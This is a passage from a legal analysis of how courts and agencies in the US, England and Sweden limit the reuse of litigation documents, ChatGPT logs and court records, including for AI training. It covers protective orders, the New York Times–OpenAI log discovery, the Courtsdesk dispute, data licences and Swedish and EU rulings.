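The simplest clause is in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, from a federal court in Minnesota in July 2025. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* reports that it bars parties from disclosing confidential data to "any generative artificial intelligence platform", with ChatGPT as the example. The ban applies whether the provider trains on the data, keeps it or deletes it at once. The law firm Fredrikson notes that the clause treats a free public chatbot the same as a business service whose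 contract rules out retention and training.

Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado wrote a more detailed clause in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). Archie Morgan, who was representing himself, claimed that his former employer, V2X, had discriminated against him. Both sides seem to have been using AI, and V2X wanted to know which tool Morgan had used on its confidential documents. Morgan proposed allowing any secure, "closed-circuit" tool whose terms did not let the provider train on uploads or have staff review them. The judge found this too weak because it dealt mostly with break-ins by outsiders. V2X's version seemed to follow the exact terms of its own contracts with AI companies.

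The judge's clause bars the parties from putting confidential information into an AI platform unless a contract prevents the provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model". The provider must also promise not to share the inputs, except with companies it needs to run the service, and those companies must accept equally strict duties. It must delete the material on request, and the party using the tool must keep written proof of all this. It is unclear whether a provider may store inputs for reasons other than training or improving its model, but the judge presumably expected some storage, since the clause requires deletion on request.

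The judge's reasons were mainly about retention. The judge referred to mainstream tools that "persistently collect and store data", and thought that sending confidential material to such a provider might already have breached the old order, which banned disclosure in general terms. The judge acknowledged that the clause would rule out most free and cheap AI tools, and that people without lawyers would suffer most. V2X's lawyers had their own systems, while Morgan probably could not afford a business account. The judge therefore warned the parties against labelling too much as confidential, and left Morgan free to use AI on anything not labelled confidential.

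V2X had also proposed a flat ban on letting anyone use confidential information to train an AI tool, which the judge did not adopt. The final clause relies on contracts with outside providers, so it fits poorly with a party that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on confidential documents using its own computers. Read literally, the clause forbids this, because there is no provider to make the required promises. But the clause is meant to keep documents from leaking to outsiders, and a party could argue that nothing leaks when the work stays in-house. V2X's ban would have prohibited in-house fine-tuning as well.

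In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, five days before the *Morgan* ruling, a Kansas judge extended the restriction to discovery documents that nobody had marked confidential. According to Boehning and Toal, the defendants argued that public AI tools retain and continually learn from what people give them, so a party might find it "practically impossible to claw back" a privileged document or delete the files when the case ends. The plaintiffs objected that losing these tools would raise their costs. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* explains that the order still allows closed business systems.

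The claim about continual learning is imprecise, because a chatbot's weights do not ordinarily change while someone is using it. The provider stores the conversation and may include it in a later training run. Until then the provider can delete the document, so a right to deletion is most useful when the provider has also promised not to train on the document. The *Morgan* clause requires both the right to deletion and the promise not to train.

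Other judges see no need for special terms. Cimplifi's *Stepping Up to the Plate* reports that Magistrate Judge Peter Kang in California rejected the defendants' changes to the court's model protective order in *Litton v. Roblox* in May 2026. Michael Berman, who runs an e-discovery consultancy, criticised a similar refusal in *Unicorn Rejects A.I. Protective Confidentiality Order* (2026). He doubted that a court's rule on using AI to prepare filings also covers what a party does with discovery material outside court, and he thinks AI clauses are becoming a standard of care. His doubt is reasonable, but a general ban on disclosure, like the one in the old *Morgan* order, may already cover uploads to a public chatbot.

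### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A document that a litigant pastes into ChatGPT becomes part of a conversation log on OpenAI's servers, and some of those logs have become evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations followed. They wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. Users had asked ChatGPT for help with things like love letters, debts and immigration problems. OpenAI had collected this data to provide a service and its opponents wanted it for a lawsuit, which reverses the usual dispute over whether documents disclosed for a lawsuit can be used for something else.

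OpenAI had to preserve its logs while the parties argued. That continuing duty ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement the court approved in October, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). For privacy reasons, the new terms excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million, the publishers asked the court for 120 million, and the two sides settled on 20 million. They then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant part. In its brief to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) proposed using search terms and matching word sequences to find conversations connected to the publishers' articles, and analysing the rest without revealing their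 text. It cited the publishers' estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations had a particular connection to their claims or works, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs in November 2025 and refused in December to reconsider. She held that conversations reproducing the publishers' articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the others could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Log Jam*, she wrote that the publishers had not conceded that nearly all the logs were irrelevant. She also told OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors suing it in a related class action.

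She answered the privacy objection with three safeguards, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify the conversations, and a protective order governed what the other side could do with discovery material. A summary by the aggregator Particle, *Judge Reaffirms Order Requiring OpenAI to Produce 20 Million De‑Identified ChatGPT Logs*, adds that only the opposing lawyers could see the logs.

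OpenAI replied that de-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but leaves the private content. Someone who tells ChatGPT about an unusual illness, a small employer and a pending asylum claim may be recognisable without a name. A confidential document from another lawsuit would also keep most of its substance. OpenAI was defending its own interests, but this is a sound objection to treating de-identified text as harmless. OpenAI also complained that the court had let the Times withhold its own staff's chat logs, while users had no voice in the case.

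District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. He found that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). He reportedly distinguished the main precedent OpenAI relied on because users had voluntarily given the company their messages and nobody disputed that OpenAI legally owned the logs. The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports Judge Wang's view that no case law requires a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible.

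A European judge, following *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, would have treated the lawsuit as a new purpose for the logs and asked whether less intrusive evidence would be enough, which OpenAI's search proposal was meant to provide. The American judges did consider privacy, but as one factor in deciding whether the request was proportionate. They gave little weight to what users had expected when they typed their messages, apart from noting that they had typed them voluntarily. The protective order does restore a purpose limit for the publishers by restricting what they can do with the logs.

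In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further stores of 78 million and 10 million logs, and told the parties to agree on how to de-identify them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026)). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and of misrepresenting for two years its ability to search its logs and training data (O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also alleged that OpenAI had redacted so much of the original sample that the court called it unusable (Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). These remain allegations, but removing enough detail to protect the users can also remove the evidence. By 2 November 2026 the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial. Rijo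 (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works covered by those claims at 10.8 million.

### After someone reads the document aloud

The exception for public hearings appears to leave a gap in the protection of disclosed documents. Suppose a bus company defends hundreds of injury claims a year in the English courts and wants to train a model to estimate the cost of future claims. In one case it receives a passenger's medical records on disclosure, and its barrister reads two paragraphs aloud at trial. Rule 31.22 then stops protecting "the document", which on a plain reading includes the pages nobody read out. Documents can also lose protection without being read aloud. In a trial that collapsed early, papers that the parties had cited in written arguments or that the judge had read might already have lost their protection, according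 to Simmons & Simmons' *Open and shut*.

The passenger can ask the judge to keep the limit in force. According to a guide by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), parties in patent cases do this routinely, and the judge will want to know why the material is truly confidential. A passenger's medical history should meet that standard. The judge's power covers "restricting" use as well as prohibiting it, so a judge could let reporters quote the evidence but forbid the company to train on it.

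An applicant has to draft the order carefully. In a patent case between 3M and Saint-Gobain, the parties agreed an order at the end of the trial that protected extracts from some of 3M's technical documents but left out scan files that Saint-Gobain had relied on. The court later refused to correct the omission (EIP, *Court refuses to close the stable door after the horse has bolted*). Only a party or the document's owner can apply under Rule 31.22, so the passenger's mother has no right to apply if the medical records also describe her, and neither do thirty colleagues named in a personnel file.

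The passenger can rely on data protection law. The UK's 2025 amendment helps scrapers but not the bus company, because the company collected the records to defend a lawsuit. Training a pricing model is a new purpose, and reading the records aloud in court does not change the original purpose. The company would also need an exception that allows it to use health data. It could cite the one for defending legal claims, but it would have to show that training on this passenger's records was necessary for that defence, which seems unlikely.

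The gap therefore mainly affects documents without personal data. If the evidence is a supplier's pricing formula or an engineering report, the GDPR does not apply, and once a party has used it in open court, the owner can hardly claim it is secret. Copyright may still limit copying, but the purpose limit ends unless a judge preserves it.

Few AI developers can use this gap directly, because the exception applies to people who already have the documents. An outsider must still obtain a copy, which in England usually means asking the court under the *Cape* rules. The likely users are frequent litigants, such as insurers and large employers, and their law firms. The Commercial Court's online pilot makes some trial documents easier for outsiders to get, and an outsider who downloads one has never given the undertaking.

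Protection is weaker in the United States. *Seattle Times* upheld an order limited to discovery before trial, so it gives little support for controlling evidence that a jury has already heard. Protective orders often don't settle whether that evidence stays restricted. For example, one from February 2026 in a case involving the drug company Amgen provides that the trial judge's orders will govern any use of confidential information in court (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Protective Order* (2026)). There is also no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so if no protective order covers a document, a party may be able to train on it even before the trial.

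## Courtsdesk and open justice in England

The undertaking binds people who receive documents from an opponent in a lawsuit. When the courts hand out information themselves, they can set conditions by agreement. A dispute over such conditions reached the UK Parliament in February 2026. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, had stopped supplying data to Courtsdesk, a company that gave journalists a searchable database of criminal cases. It did so because Courtsdesk had let an AI firm process some of the data.

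### A news feed from the magistrates' courts

Nearly all criminal cases in England and Wales start in the magistrates' courts. These courts produce lists of upcoming hearings and registers of results that give the charge, outcome and sentence. Journalists could get this information from HM Courts & Tribunals Service, but only piecemeal. Courtsdesk, co-founded by former newspaper journalist Enda Leahy, proposed to combine it into a single national feed for newsrooms. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *UK funding to shore up commercial viability of court reporting* (2020), a UK government fund for public interest journalism selected the project that year.

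HMCTS began sending Courtsdesk its data in 2020 under a pilot agreement. The pilot aimed to find out how a "national digital news feed of listings and registers" could improve court coverage, according to The Times, quoted in beSpacific's *Ministry of Justice orders deletion of UK's largest court reporting archive*. More than 1,500 reporters from 39 outlets used the service, according to Legal Cheek's *Ministry of Justice orders deletion of the UK's largest court reporting database* (2026). The chair of the Commons Justice Committee reminded the Ministry of Justice in a letter, *Courtsdesk* (2026), that it had judged the pilot a success.

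Ministers later said in a written answer that Courtsdesk had agreed not to give the data to another company without notifying HMCTS or getting its authorisation (Parallel Parliament, *Law Reporting*, 2026). Another answer gives a stricter version, under which only journalists could receive the data unless HMCTS gave permission (Parallel Parliament, *Courtsdesk*, 2026). According to a further answer, also in Parallel Parliament, the company could not keep court data for more than six months.

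Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the Lords that Courtsdesk received the registers "for one purpose only: to share it with bona fide journalists" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). As she described it, the agreement with Courtsdesk set a stricter purpose limitation than the GDPR, which allows new uses that are compatible with the original purpose. But Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, called the agreement, which the previous government had made, "too informal, too baggy and too loose".

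### The notice, the debates and the reprieve

The most detailed account of how the pilot ended is Leahy's *Between a Rock and a Hard Case* (2026). Courtsdesk sent HMCTS its report on the pilot in September 2024, and Sackman approved a formal agreement ten months later. HMCTS then asked for technical details and a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data, and raised a concern about a test feature. On 19 November 2025 it told Courtsdesk to stop receiving court data and to delete everything it held within a month.

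Courtsdesk's lawyers sent the formal letter required before a judicial review, in which a court decides whether a government decision was lawful. The government moved the deadline to 9 February 2026. According to Leahy, its lawyers then argued that the pilot agreement had expired, so the company had no contract or licence and no standing to challenge the decision. Leahy replied that HMCTS could not end an arrangement for breach of an agreement while denying that the agreement existed. The government's argument was also risky because, if the agreement had expired, its ban on passing data to other companies may have expired too, leaving only data protection law to limit what Courtsdesk did.

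On 10 February Sackman answered an urgent question in the Commons, in a debate that Westminster Brief reproduces. Opposition members asked why her department had ignored 16 letters from Courtsdesk, and one cited HMCTS's finding that its listings were accurate about 4 per cent of the time. Sackman replied that nobody was deleting court records. She said Courtsdesk held copies of lists and some outcomes, HMCTS still had the originals, and reporters could still ask for them.

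That was true, but Courtsdesk linked the hearings in each case, a service HMCTS did not offer. This let reporters see restrictions on publication that a judge had imposed at an earlier hearing. Leahy writes that the archive identified 261,525 cases with such restrictions and 1.6 million cases heard without advance notice to the press. Nobody could have produced the second figure by looking up cases one at a time.

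A judicial review might have cost £150,000, plus the government's costs if Courtsdesk lost. Leahy decided not to risk it, and announced that the company would delete its 4.8 million records on 19 February. On 18 February, government lawyers asked it to delay the deletion. The law firm Wiggin, in *Open Justice*, described this as a withdrawal of the order, and Courtsdesk's solicitors, Bristows (2026), called it "a significant victory".

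On 27 February Sackman wrote that she had met Leahy, and that the ministry might restore the service if Courtsdesk could show that it would follow data protection requirements. She also pointed to the six-month limit. The archive goes back to 2020, so this is a stronger objection to it than the AI test was. Leahy says HMCTS approved the service dozens of times after the pilot agreement ran out, which suggests that it tolerated the breach.

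### What the AI firm did with the data

Sackman told the Commons that Courtsdesk had shared information about at least 700 cases with an AI company. In a written answer of 27 February, she said the information included full names, addresses and dates of birth. Levitt added that Courtsdesk had neither asked nor told the ministry, and that it was "less than transparent" once the ministry found out.

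Leahy responds in The Journal's *UK's Ministry of Justice orders deletion of court reporting database* that Courtsdesk hired the firm to test an idea and did not share the data. He says the contract allowed the firm to use the data only to provide services to Courtsdesk, and barred it from passing them on or training any AI model. Lord Jackson, a Conservative peer, told the Lords that security-cleared engineers had built the feature in an encrypted, EU-based test environment that deleted its contents every 24 hours. Sackman said Courtsdesk accepted it had broken the agreement, but Leahy denies this.

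The ministry's own data protection officer advised Sackman that the incident did not meet the threshold for a report to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. She told the Commons this and said she had asked for another look. The Conservative peer Lord Keen centred his criticism on the advice in the Lords the next day. The Journal attributes the conclusion to the regulator, but the regulator had received no report at the time of the debate. Under the GDPR, an organisation must report a personal data breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The officer therefore seems to have thought either that the risk was low or that this was not a breach in the legal sense. That view fits badly with the minister's talk of a company "prepared to put victims' personal data at risk", though it does not contradict the claim that Courtsdesk broke its agreement.

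Lord Keen also argued that the AI firm was not a "third party". He was right about the definition, which excludes processors, meaning companies that handle data on someone else's instructions. But the ministry complained that Courtsdesk had broken the agreement, which, as Sackman reports it, covered any other company. Keen's description of the work as "sub-processing" may help the ministry. If Courtsdesk was itself a processor for HMCTS, Article 28 of the GDPR required it to get written authorisation before bringing in another. If Courtsdesk decided for itself how to use the data, only the agreement prevented it from hiring a processor without permission.

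No minister alleged in these debates or written answers that anyone had trained a model on the data. Sackman said only that an AI company "will do who knows what with it". Levitt said that the ministry had not seen the contract, so Leahy's description of its terms is the main evidence that training was prohibited. The nightly deletion is weak evidence against training, because it would not undo any training already done. The public record therefore doesn't establish that any training took place, and it contains no technical inspection that would rule it out.

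If Leahy's description is accurate, Courtsdesk kept to the purpose of the pilot, because the firm was testing a tool for journalists. But it arguably broke the restriction on who could handle the data. Training a general chatbot on the registers would have been a much clearer departure from the purpose, and no contract with the contractor could have remedied it.

### What open justice entitles the public to see

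Both sides in Parliament appealed to open justice, a principle English judges developed in cases about individual hearings. *Scott v Scott* began with a wife's petition to annul her marriage, which a judge heard in private. She won and sent copies of the transcript to her husband's father, his sister and one other person, and her husband accused her of contempt. In 1913 the House of Lords held that the judge had no power to close the hearing merely to spare the public embarrassing evidence, and that even a valid order would not have required permanent silence about the hearing. Judges could sit in private only where publicity would defeat justice, as in a dispute over a secret manufacturing process.

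Attending a hearing is less useful when the judge has read the arguments beforehand. The Guardian faced this problem when reporting on two men whom the United States wanted to extradite over bribes to Nigerian officials. It asked the magistrates' court for the written arguments and sworn statements that the judge had used, and the court refused. In *Guardian News and Media v City of Westminster Magistrates' Court* (2012), the Court of Appeal granted the newspaper access. Lord Justice Toulson held that courts should by default allow access to any document that a party had placed before the judge and referred to in the hearing. The case for access would be particularly strong where the applicant had a serious journalistic purpose, but the court still had to weigh the value of the material against any risk of harm.

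The Supreme Court built on this in *Cape*, accepting that outsiders other than journalists, such as the asbestos victims' group, can qualify, but it sent most of the group's request back to the trial judge. It also made practicality part of the test, so a judge may refuse if finding and copying the papers would take more effort than the request justifies. Someone who asks after the trial may find that the papers have gone.

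These rulings concern a person who asks about a particular case and can explain the request, and they don't give anyone a claim to the records of every case at once. A judge hearing an individual application can see whose medical history is in the papers and refuse those pages, but no judge can do that for 4.8 million records. The harm also grows with the size of the collection, because a searchable archive lets employers screen applicants, which is the danger Adams saw in the employment register.

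The European Court of Human Rights accepted similar reasoning in a 2017 case against Finland. Anyone could look up a Finn's taxable income at a tax office, but the authorities had stopped a company from publishing this information for about 1.2 million people. The court found no breach of the company's freedom of expression.

Still, some of the public scrutiny that *Cape* is meant to serve requires bulk data. Courtsdesk needed it to count unannounced hearings, and researchers need it to study whether tribunals treat similar claims alike. These are strong reasons for the authorities to grant bulk access for such projects. These reasons give much less support to a developer who wants legal prose as training text, because the public learns nothing about the courts from the training itself.

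### The National Archives' conditions on judgments

The National Archives built this distinction between single records and bulk use into its licences for Find Case Law. Its Open Justice Licence, which covers ordinary reuse, requires people to credit the source, use the current version and delete judgments that the service withdraws. The licence does not cover "computational analysis", including indexing by search engines. The National Archives says that a separate licence for such work protects personal data and the administration of justice.

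The National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence* lists the 29 questions in the application for the separate licence. Applicants must state their purpose and answer yes-or-no questions about whether they will focus on particular individuals, anonymise people before the analysis, and tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. They must also accept nine principles, which the Ministry of Justice set in 2023, and explain the risks their project poses under each.

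Several of the principles respond to weaknesses in the collection. Find Case Law is incomplete, so an analysis of it can mislead people about the courts or a particular person, and licensees must acknowledge the gaps. They must also consider how to prevent jigsaw identification, where someone combines details to work out who an anonymous person is. The discoverability principle distinguishes "publicly available" from "readily available" information and forbids licensees to put the contents of judgments on search engines. This rule almost exactly addresses the ambulance worker's complaint about Google searches.

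The licence depends on the applicant's purpose. The template in The National Archives' *Re-use of Court Judgments and Tribunal Decisions* (2024) lets the licensee copy and analyse the judgments only for a purpose written into the licence. A commercial licence lasts five years. An applicant whose project is high-risk but otherwise acceptable gets a one-year research licence instead. When a licence ends, the licensee must return or erase all copies and certify that it has done so.

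That last duty clearly applies to a search database, but how it applies to a trained model is unclear. The template refers to "copies of the Licensed Material", and a model's weights ordinarily aren't copies, except of any passages the model memorized. In the National Archives' own example of a good application, a fictional company promises to remove withdrawn decisions from its training datasets, but this has no effect on a model it has already trained. The company's promise to anonymise every name before processing is a more useful safeguard because it takes effect before training begins.

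The law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the licensees, told The National Archives that it would train small language-processing models on the judgments and release them as open source. The models were meant to extract and classify data, so they may reveal little about the people in the cases, but anyone could download and use them without signing the Archives' licence and would not be bound by its conditions.

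The separate licence grants rights under copyright and database law, but it also expressly excludes personal data, which matters most to people named in judgments. The National Archives cannot offer much more, because it handles the judgments on behalf of the courts "for publication purposes only", as it explains in *Public sector re-use*. A licensee that trains on judgments therefore needs its own legal basis for using the personal data, as ordinary reusers do.

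Copyright law also makes the rule weaker for researchers. UK law allows someone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and the Open Justice Licence preserves such exceptions. A university might therefore have a fair argument that it needs no licence, though several have applied for one. Commercial developers have no comparable exception. Enforcement looks light for both groups. The National Archives was asked in the same freedom of information request how it monitors licensees. It described tracking expiry dates, sending notices of withdrawn judgments and answering questions, and it mentioned no inspections.

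### The licence that followed the dispute

According to Sackman, HMCTS was already preparing a licence for court data, open to Courtsdesk and others, when it learned about the AI firm. On 18 February 2026, the day government lawyers paused the deletion, HMCTS published a notice to ask companies and journalists about retention periods, permitted uses and possible restrictions (Ministry of Justice, *HMCTS Third Party Courts Data License*, 2026). Sackman had told the Commons that licences would be available from March, but applications did not open until 15 July.

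By then the government's online Court and Tribunal Hearings service had added all criminal lists. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services* (2026), anyone can read the public lists free and without registering, while journalists and lawyers who verify their identity see more detail. Levitt had told the Lords that reporters see more because they know the rules on contempt of court and have agreed to a protocol on using the data.

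Anyone who wants to analyse the lists by machine needs the new licence. HMCTS (2026) defines computational analysis as processing data in bulk and at a scale that requires a machine. A person who reads thousands of entries by hand does not need a licence. Applicants must submit a data protection impact assessment, and a panel chaired by a judge considers whether the proposed use is lawful and consistent with open justice. The licence is free, and HMCTS can grant it to many companies, which ends Courtsdesk's position as the only recipient of such a feed.

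The HMCTS licence comes in two versions, according to the Law Gazette. A one-year experimental licence lets a developer build a prototype but not release it to customers or the public. Commercial services need a three-year licence, which high-risk projects cannot get. HMCTS counts as high-risk any tool that gives fully automated legal advice, predicts a decision directly for a client, or profiles individuals such as judges. Unlike The National Archives, HMCTS claims the power to license restricted data such as the parties' names, based on the lord chancellor's duty to run an effective court service. Its licensees therefore have clearer permission to use personal data than Find Case Law offers, though they must still comply with data protection law.

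Beyond the Vote's summary of the minister's letter lists a ban on "LLM sharing" among the safeguards, along with a ban on search engine indexing. The phrase most naturally covers sending court data to an outside company's large language model (LLM), which would rule out supplying the data as training text for a general chatbot. It may also stop a company like Courtsdesk from testing a feature on someone else's model, even under a contract that forbids training. A licensee seems freer to train a small model of its own, for example to spot reporting restrictions in court lists, if the panel approves the purpose.

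## Criminal judgments in bulk in Sweden

HMCTS can attach terms to court data because nobody in England has a right to receive it in bulk. In Sweden everyone has a constitutional right to see official documents unless a secrecy rule applies. The right goes back to the Freedom of the Press Act of 1766. A criminal judgment is an official document, and details that were secret earlier in the case generally become public once the court includes them in its judgment. Swedish courts therefore used to give criminal judgments to anyone who asked, even in bulk, according to the Swedish Supreme Court's *Decision Ä 3457-24* (2025).

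Another constitutional law, the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression, protects what people do with the documents. It covers news agencies automatically. Other database owners can apply to the Swedish Press and Broadcasting Authority for a publishing certificate (*utgivningsbevis*), which gives similar protection. The authority does not examine a database's content or purpose before issuing one, as two justices noted in the Swedish Supreme Court's *Decision Ä 3169-24* (2025). Under Sweden's Data Protection Act, the GDPR does not apply to the extent that it would conflict with either constitutional law.

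A company with a certificate could copy thousands of criminal judgments and charge for searches by name. The people named in them could not rely on the GDPR to have their data erased and could only pursue the company for defamation, which is hard to prove when the information is true. When the certificates were introduced, Parliament's constitutional committee had worried that they might protect databases that were simply registers of people. The government later proposed two bills to improve the balance for data about offences, but neither became law.

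### The secrecy rule that looks at the recipient

The GDPR became relevant again through chapter 21, section 7 of the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act. Most secrecy rules depend on what the information is, but section 7 makes personal data secret if the authority can presume that the recipient will process it in breach of the GDPR.

Swedish legislators adopted a similar rule in 1973, the same year an American report proposed fair information practices. They did so partly to control people who extract data from existing registers to build new ones for other purposes. Purpose limitation addresses the same concern, which has been part of Swedish access law since then.

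An authority has to consider section 7 only if concrete circumstances suggest that the recipient will break the rules. The standard example is a request for mass extraction. A court will normally release a single judgment without this review, but a request for two years of judgments gives it a reason to consider how the recipient will use them. The court needs only a reasonable presumption that the processing would be unlawful, not a full assessment.

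A Swedish court that sends out documents on request knows who is asking and how much they want, so it can consider the new use before it releases anything, unlike a British tribunal that posts its judgments on an open website.

### Siren and Trobar

Siren is a news agency that monitors public authorities and supplies news material to newspapers, magazines and broadcasters. Its database includes criminal judgments. Siren asked a court of appeal in northern Sweden for a large number of judgments, decisions, case registers and indictments. The court released them on the conditions that Siren use the personal data only for journalism and not give the public or paying customers people's names, addresses or identity numbers through its database. Siren appealed to have the conditions removed.

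Trobar runs a legal database under a publishing certificate. It collects documents from courts and prosecutors and sells access to companies and organisations it has vetted. Many customers use the database for background checks, and Trobar can notify them when a particular identity number appears in a document. Trobar asked Umeå District Court for judgments and other records in criminal cases. The district court refused because of the scale and content of the request, and the court of appeal agreed.

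Seven justices of the Supreme Court decided both cases on 25 February 2025. They accepted that legislators had probably meant to exempt constitutionally protected activities from the GDPR entirely, but held that this was incompatible with EU law. Criminal judgments contain sensitive details about victims and witnesses as well as defendants. If courts released them on a large scale to companies that the GDPR did not bind, the people named would have almost no protection. The justices relied on two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the Latvian case about drivers' penalty points and a 2024 Finnish case. In the Finnish case, the CJEU had held that a court may not disclose convictions from its register for the sake of public access unless the person asking shows a specific interest.

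The Swedish Supreme Court did not strike down the legislation. It noted that the Data Protection Act sets the GDPR aside only where the GDPR conflicts with the Freedom of the Press Act, which itself allows parliament to make information secret. Keeping a document secret under section 7 therefore creates no conflict. The court concluded that an authority should use the GDPR as a "freestanding yardstick", asking whether the recipient's processing would meet the GDPR's standards without deciding whether the GDPR binds that recipient.

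Both companies failed this test. They had asked for many documents, had made similar requests before, and already processed this kind of data extensively. The justices presumed a breach of Article 10, the GDPR's strict rule on data about convictions, so the personal data in the documents was secret.

Two justices, Henrik Jermsten and Thomas Bull, thought the GDPR's main rules did not apply to the work of a news agency like Siren, so nobody could presume that Siren would break them. This is a fair objection to the "yardstick", which lets a court withhold documents because of rules that the recipient may have no duty to follow. The majority answered that EU law did not allow such a broad exemption, even for journalism.

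### Release with conditions

The justices still ordered the release of the documents, because Swedish law requires an authority to release information with a condition, called a reservation, if the condition would remove the risk that makes the information secret. Under the final wording of the reservation, Siren may not make the documents available "in whatever form" if doing so would give the public or its customers people's names, identity numbers or addresses. It also may not offer searches that lead to those details. It may still name people in its own news articles.

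The Supreme Court dropped the lower court's condition that Siren could use the data only for journalism. The change was meant to help Siren publish edited news, but it also replaced a limit on why Siren could use the data with a limit on what it can share with others. The conditions do not restrict what Siren does with the documents internally.

The justices imposed the same conditions on Trobar and also banned it from sending customers notifications that would let them monitor whether a particular person appears in the documents. They acknowledged that Trobar could not run its background-check service under these conditions, so releasing the documents might seem pointless. They released the documents anyway because Trobar also published some news.

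Jermsten and Bull would have decided by purpose, giving Siren everything without conditions and Trobar nothing. Trobar mainly wanted the data for background checks, and they thought people's privacy outweighed that interest. Agneta Bäcklund agreed with the majority that the data was secret but doubted that any condition could remove the risk when a company processes so much data about offences. Her objection is more practical, because a court that has handed over thousands of judgments cannot easily check what the recipient does with them.

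The law firm Schjødt (2025) warned that putting privacy ahead of public access has a "chilling effect" on investigative journalism and academic research. The criticism is strongest for newsrooms that subscribe to a database like Siren's. They can still read Siren's articles, but a reporter who wants to know whether a council candidate has a conviction can no longer search the judgments by name. She would have to ask individual courts, with some idea of which ones to ask. The law firm Setterwalls (2025) noted that companies that check job applicants also lose a tool.

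Researchers would probably lose less, since studying sentencing patterns doesn't require publishing names. But the majority's criticism of the Swedish exemption also covered academic work, so a university that requests judgments in bulk can expect the same review.

The justices replied that the adjusted conditions protect journalism and that a court could do no more. Petter Asp, who took part in both decisions, said in the Swedish Supreme Court's summary that a more comprehensive balance between free expression and data protection needs legislation. His point is sound, because the court could decide only how to apply a secrecy rule to the requests before it, while the underlying problem was the breadth of the certificates.

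### Two years of judgments for an AI company

Next, Qura, a Swedish legal database company with a publishing certificate, asked the Göta Court of Appeal for all its judgments and most of its final decisions from October 2023 to September 2025. The court released them but imposed Siren's conditions on the whole collection, including non-criminal judgments. Qura accepted conditions for criminal cases but appealed against them for the rest.

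In June 2026 the Supreme Court largely agreed with Qura. Its decision, published in Swedish as Högsta domstolen's *Beslut Ä 9385-25* (2026), keeps the conditions for criminal cases and other documents that link a person to an offence. The company gets everything else without conditions, including judgments with information about health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation.

The reason is a special exception in the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression, which allows ordinary legislation to prohibit publishing such information in searchable collections that pose particular risks to privacy. Parliament has never passed a law specifically for this, and Publicistklubben (2025), a Swedish association of publicists, noted disagreement about whether the GDPR counts as one. The justices held that it does, following the Supreme Administrative Court. The GDPR therefore binds Qura when it publishes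 health data, and the privacy regulator can punish violations. The justices saw no particular reason to think that Qura would break the rules, so the data was not secret.

If courts use conditions as a substitute for regulation, they need them only where the GDPR might not apply to the recipient. That would explain the seemingly backwards result that a judgment about a shoplifter comes with conditions, while a civil judgment that describes someone's illness may come without any.

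Qura is an AI company. LegalTechTalk describes its product as a search engine that takes questions in ordinary language and finds passages in legal databases without generating summaries, which is retrieval and not training. The ABA Journal's *Legal tech company Legora acquires AI-native legal research platform Qura* reports that Legora, a larger legal AI company in Stockholm, announced in April 2026 that it was buying Qura. The justices discussed none of this. They treated Qura as a database company that also did some journalism, and their conditions for criminal cases concern what customers can read or search.

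### Selling access to convictions

Lexbase is a Swedish website where anyone who pays can search for people and companies that have been through the criminal courts. It published a January 2011 judgment convicting a man whom the CJEU calls ND. He asked for his data to be erased, but the judgment stayed online until February 2024, when the site's operator removed it under its own storage policy. ND sued the operator in Attunda District Court for 300,000 kronor, about 26,000 euros. The operator replied that it had a publishing certificate, so the GDPR did not apply and his only remedy was defamation law. The court asked the CJEU whether EU law allows a publishing certificate to have these effects.

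Article 85 of the GDPR tells EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and lets them make exemptions for journalistic, academic, artistic and literary purposes. Sweden had argued in effect that it could go further to protect expression generally. On 9 July 2026, in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026), case C-199/24, the CJEU held that this list of purposes is complete, so a country cannot exempt a database merely because it has a certificate.

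The judges also held that people must be able to complain to a regulator, sue the company and claim compensation under the GDPR itself, because Article 85 does not list the chapter on remedies among those from which countries may depart. National legislators can set the procedure, but they cannot add substantive conditions or leave someone in ND's position with only defamation law to rely on. This part of the ruling applies whether or not Lexbase does journalism.

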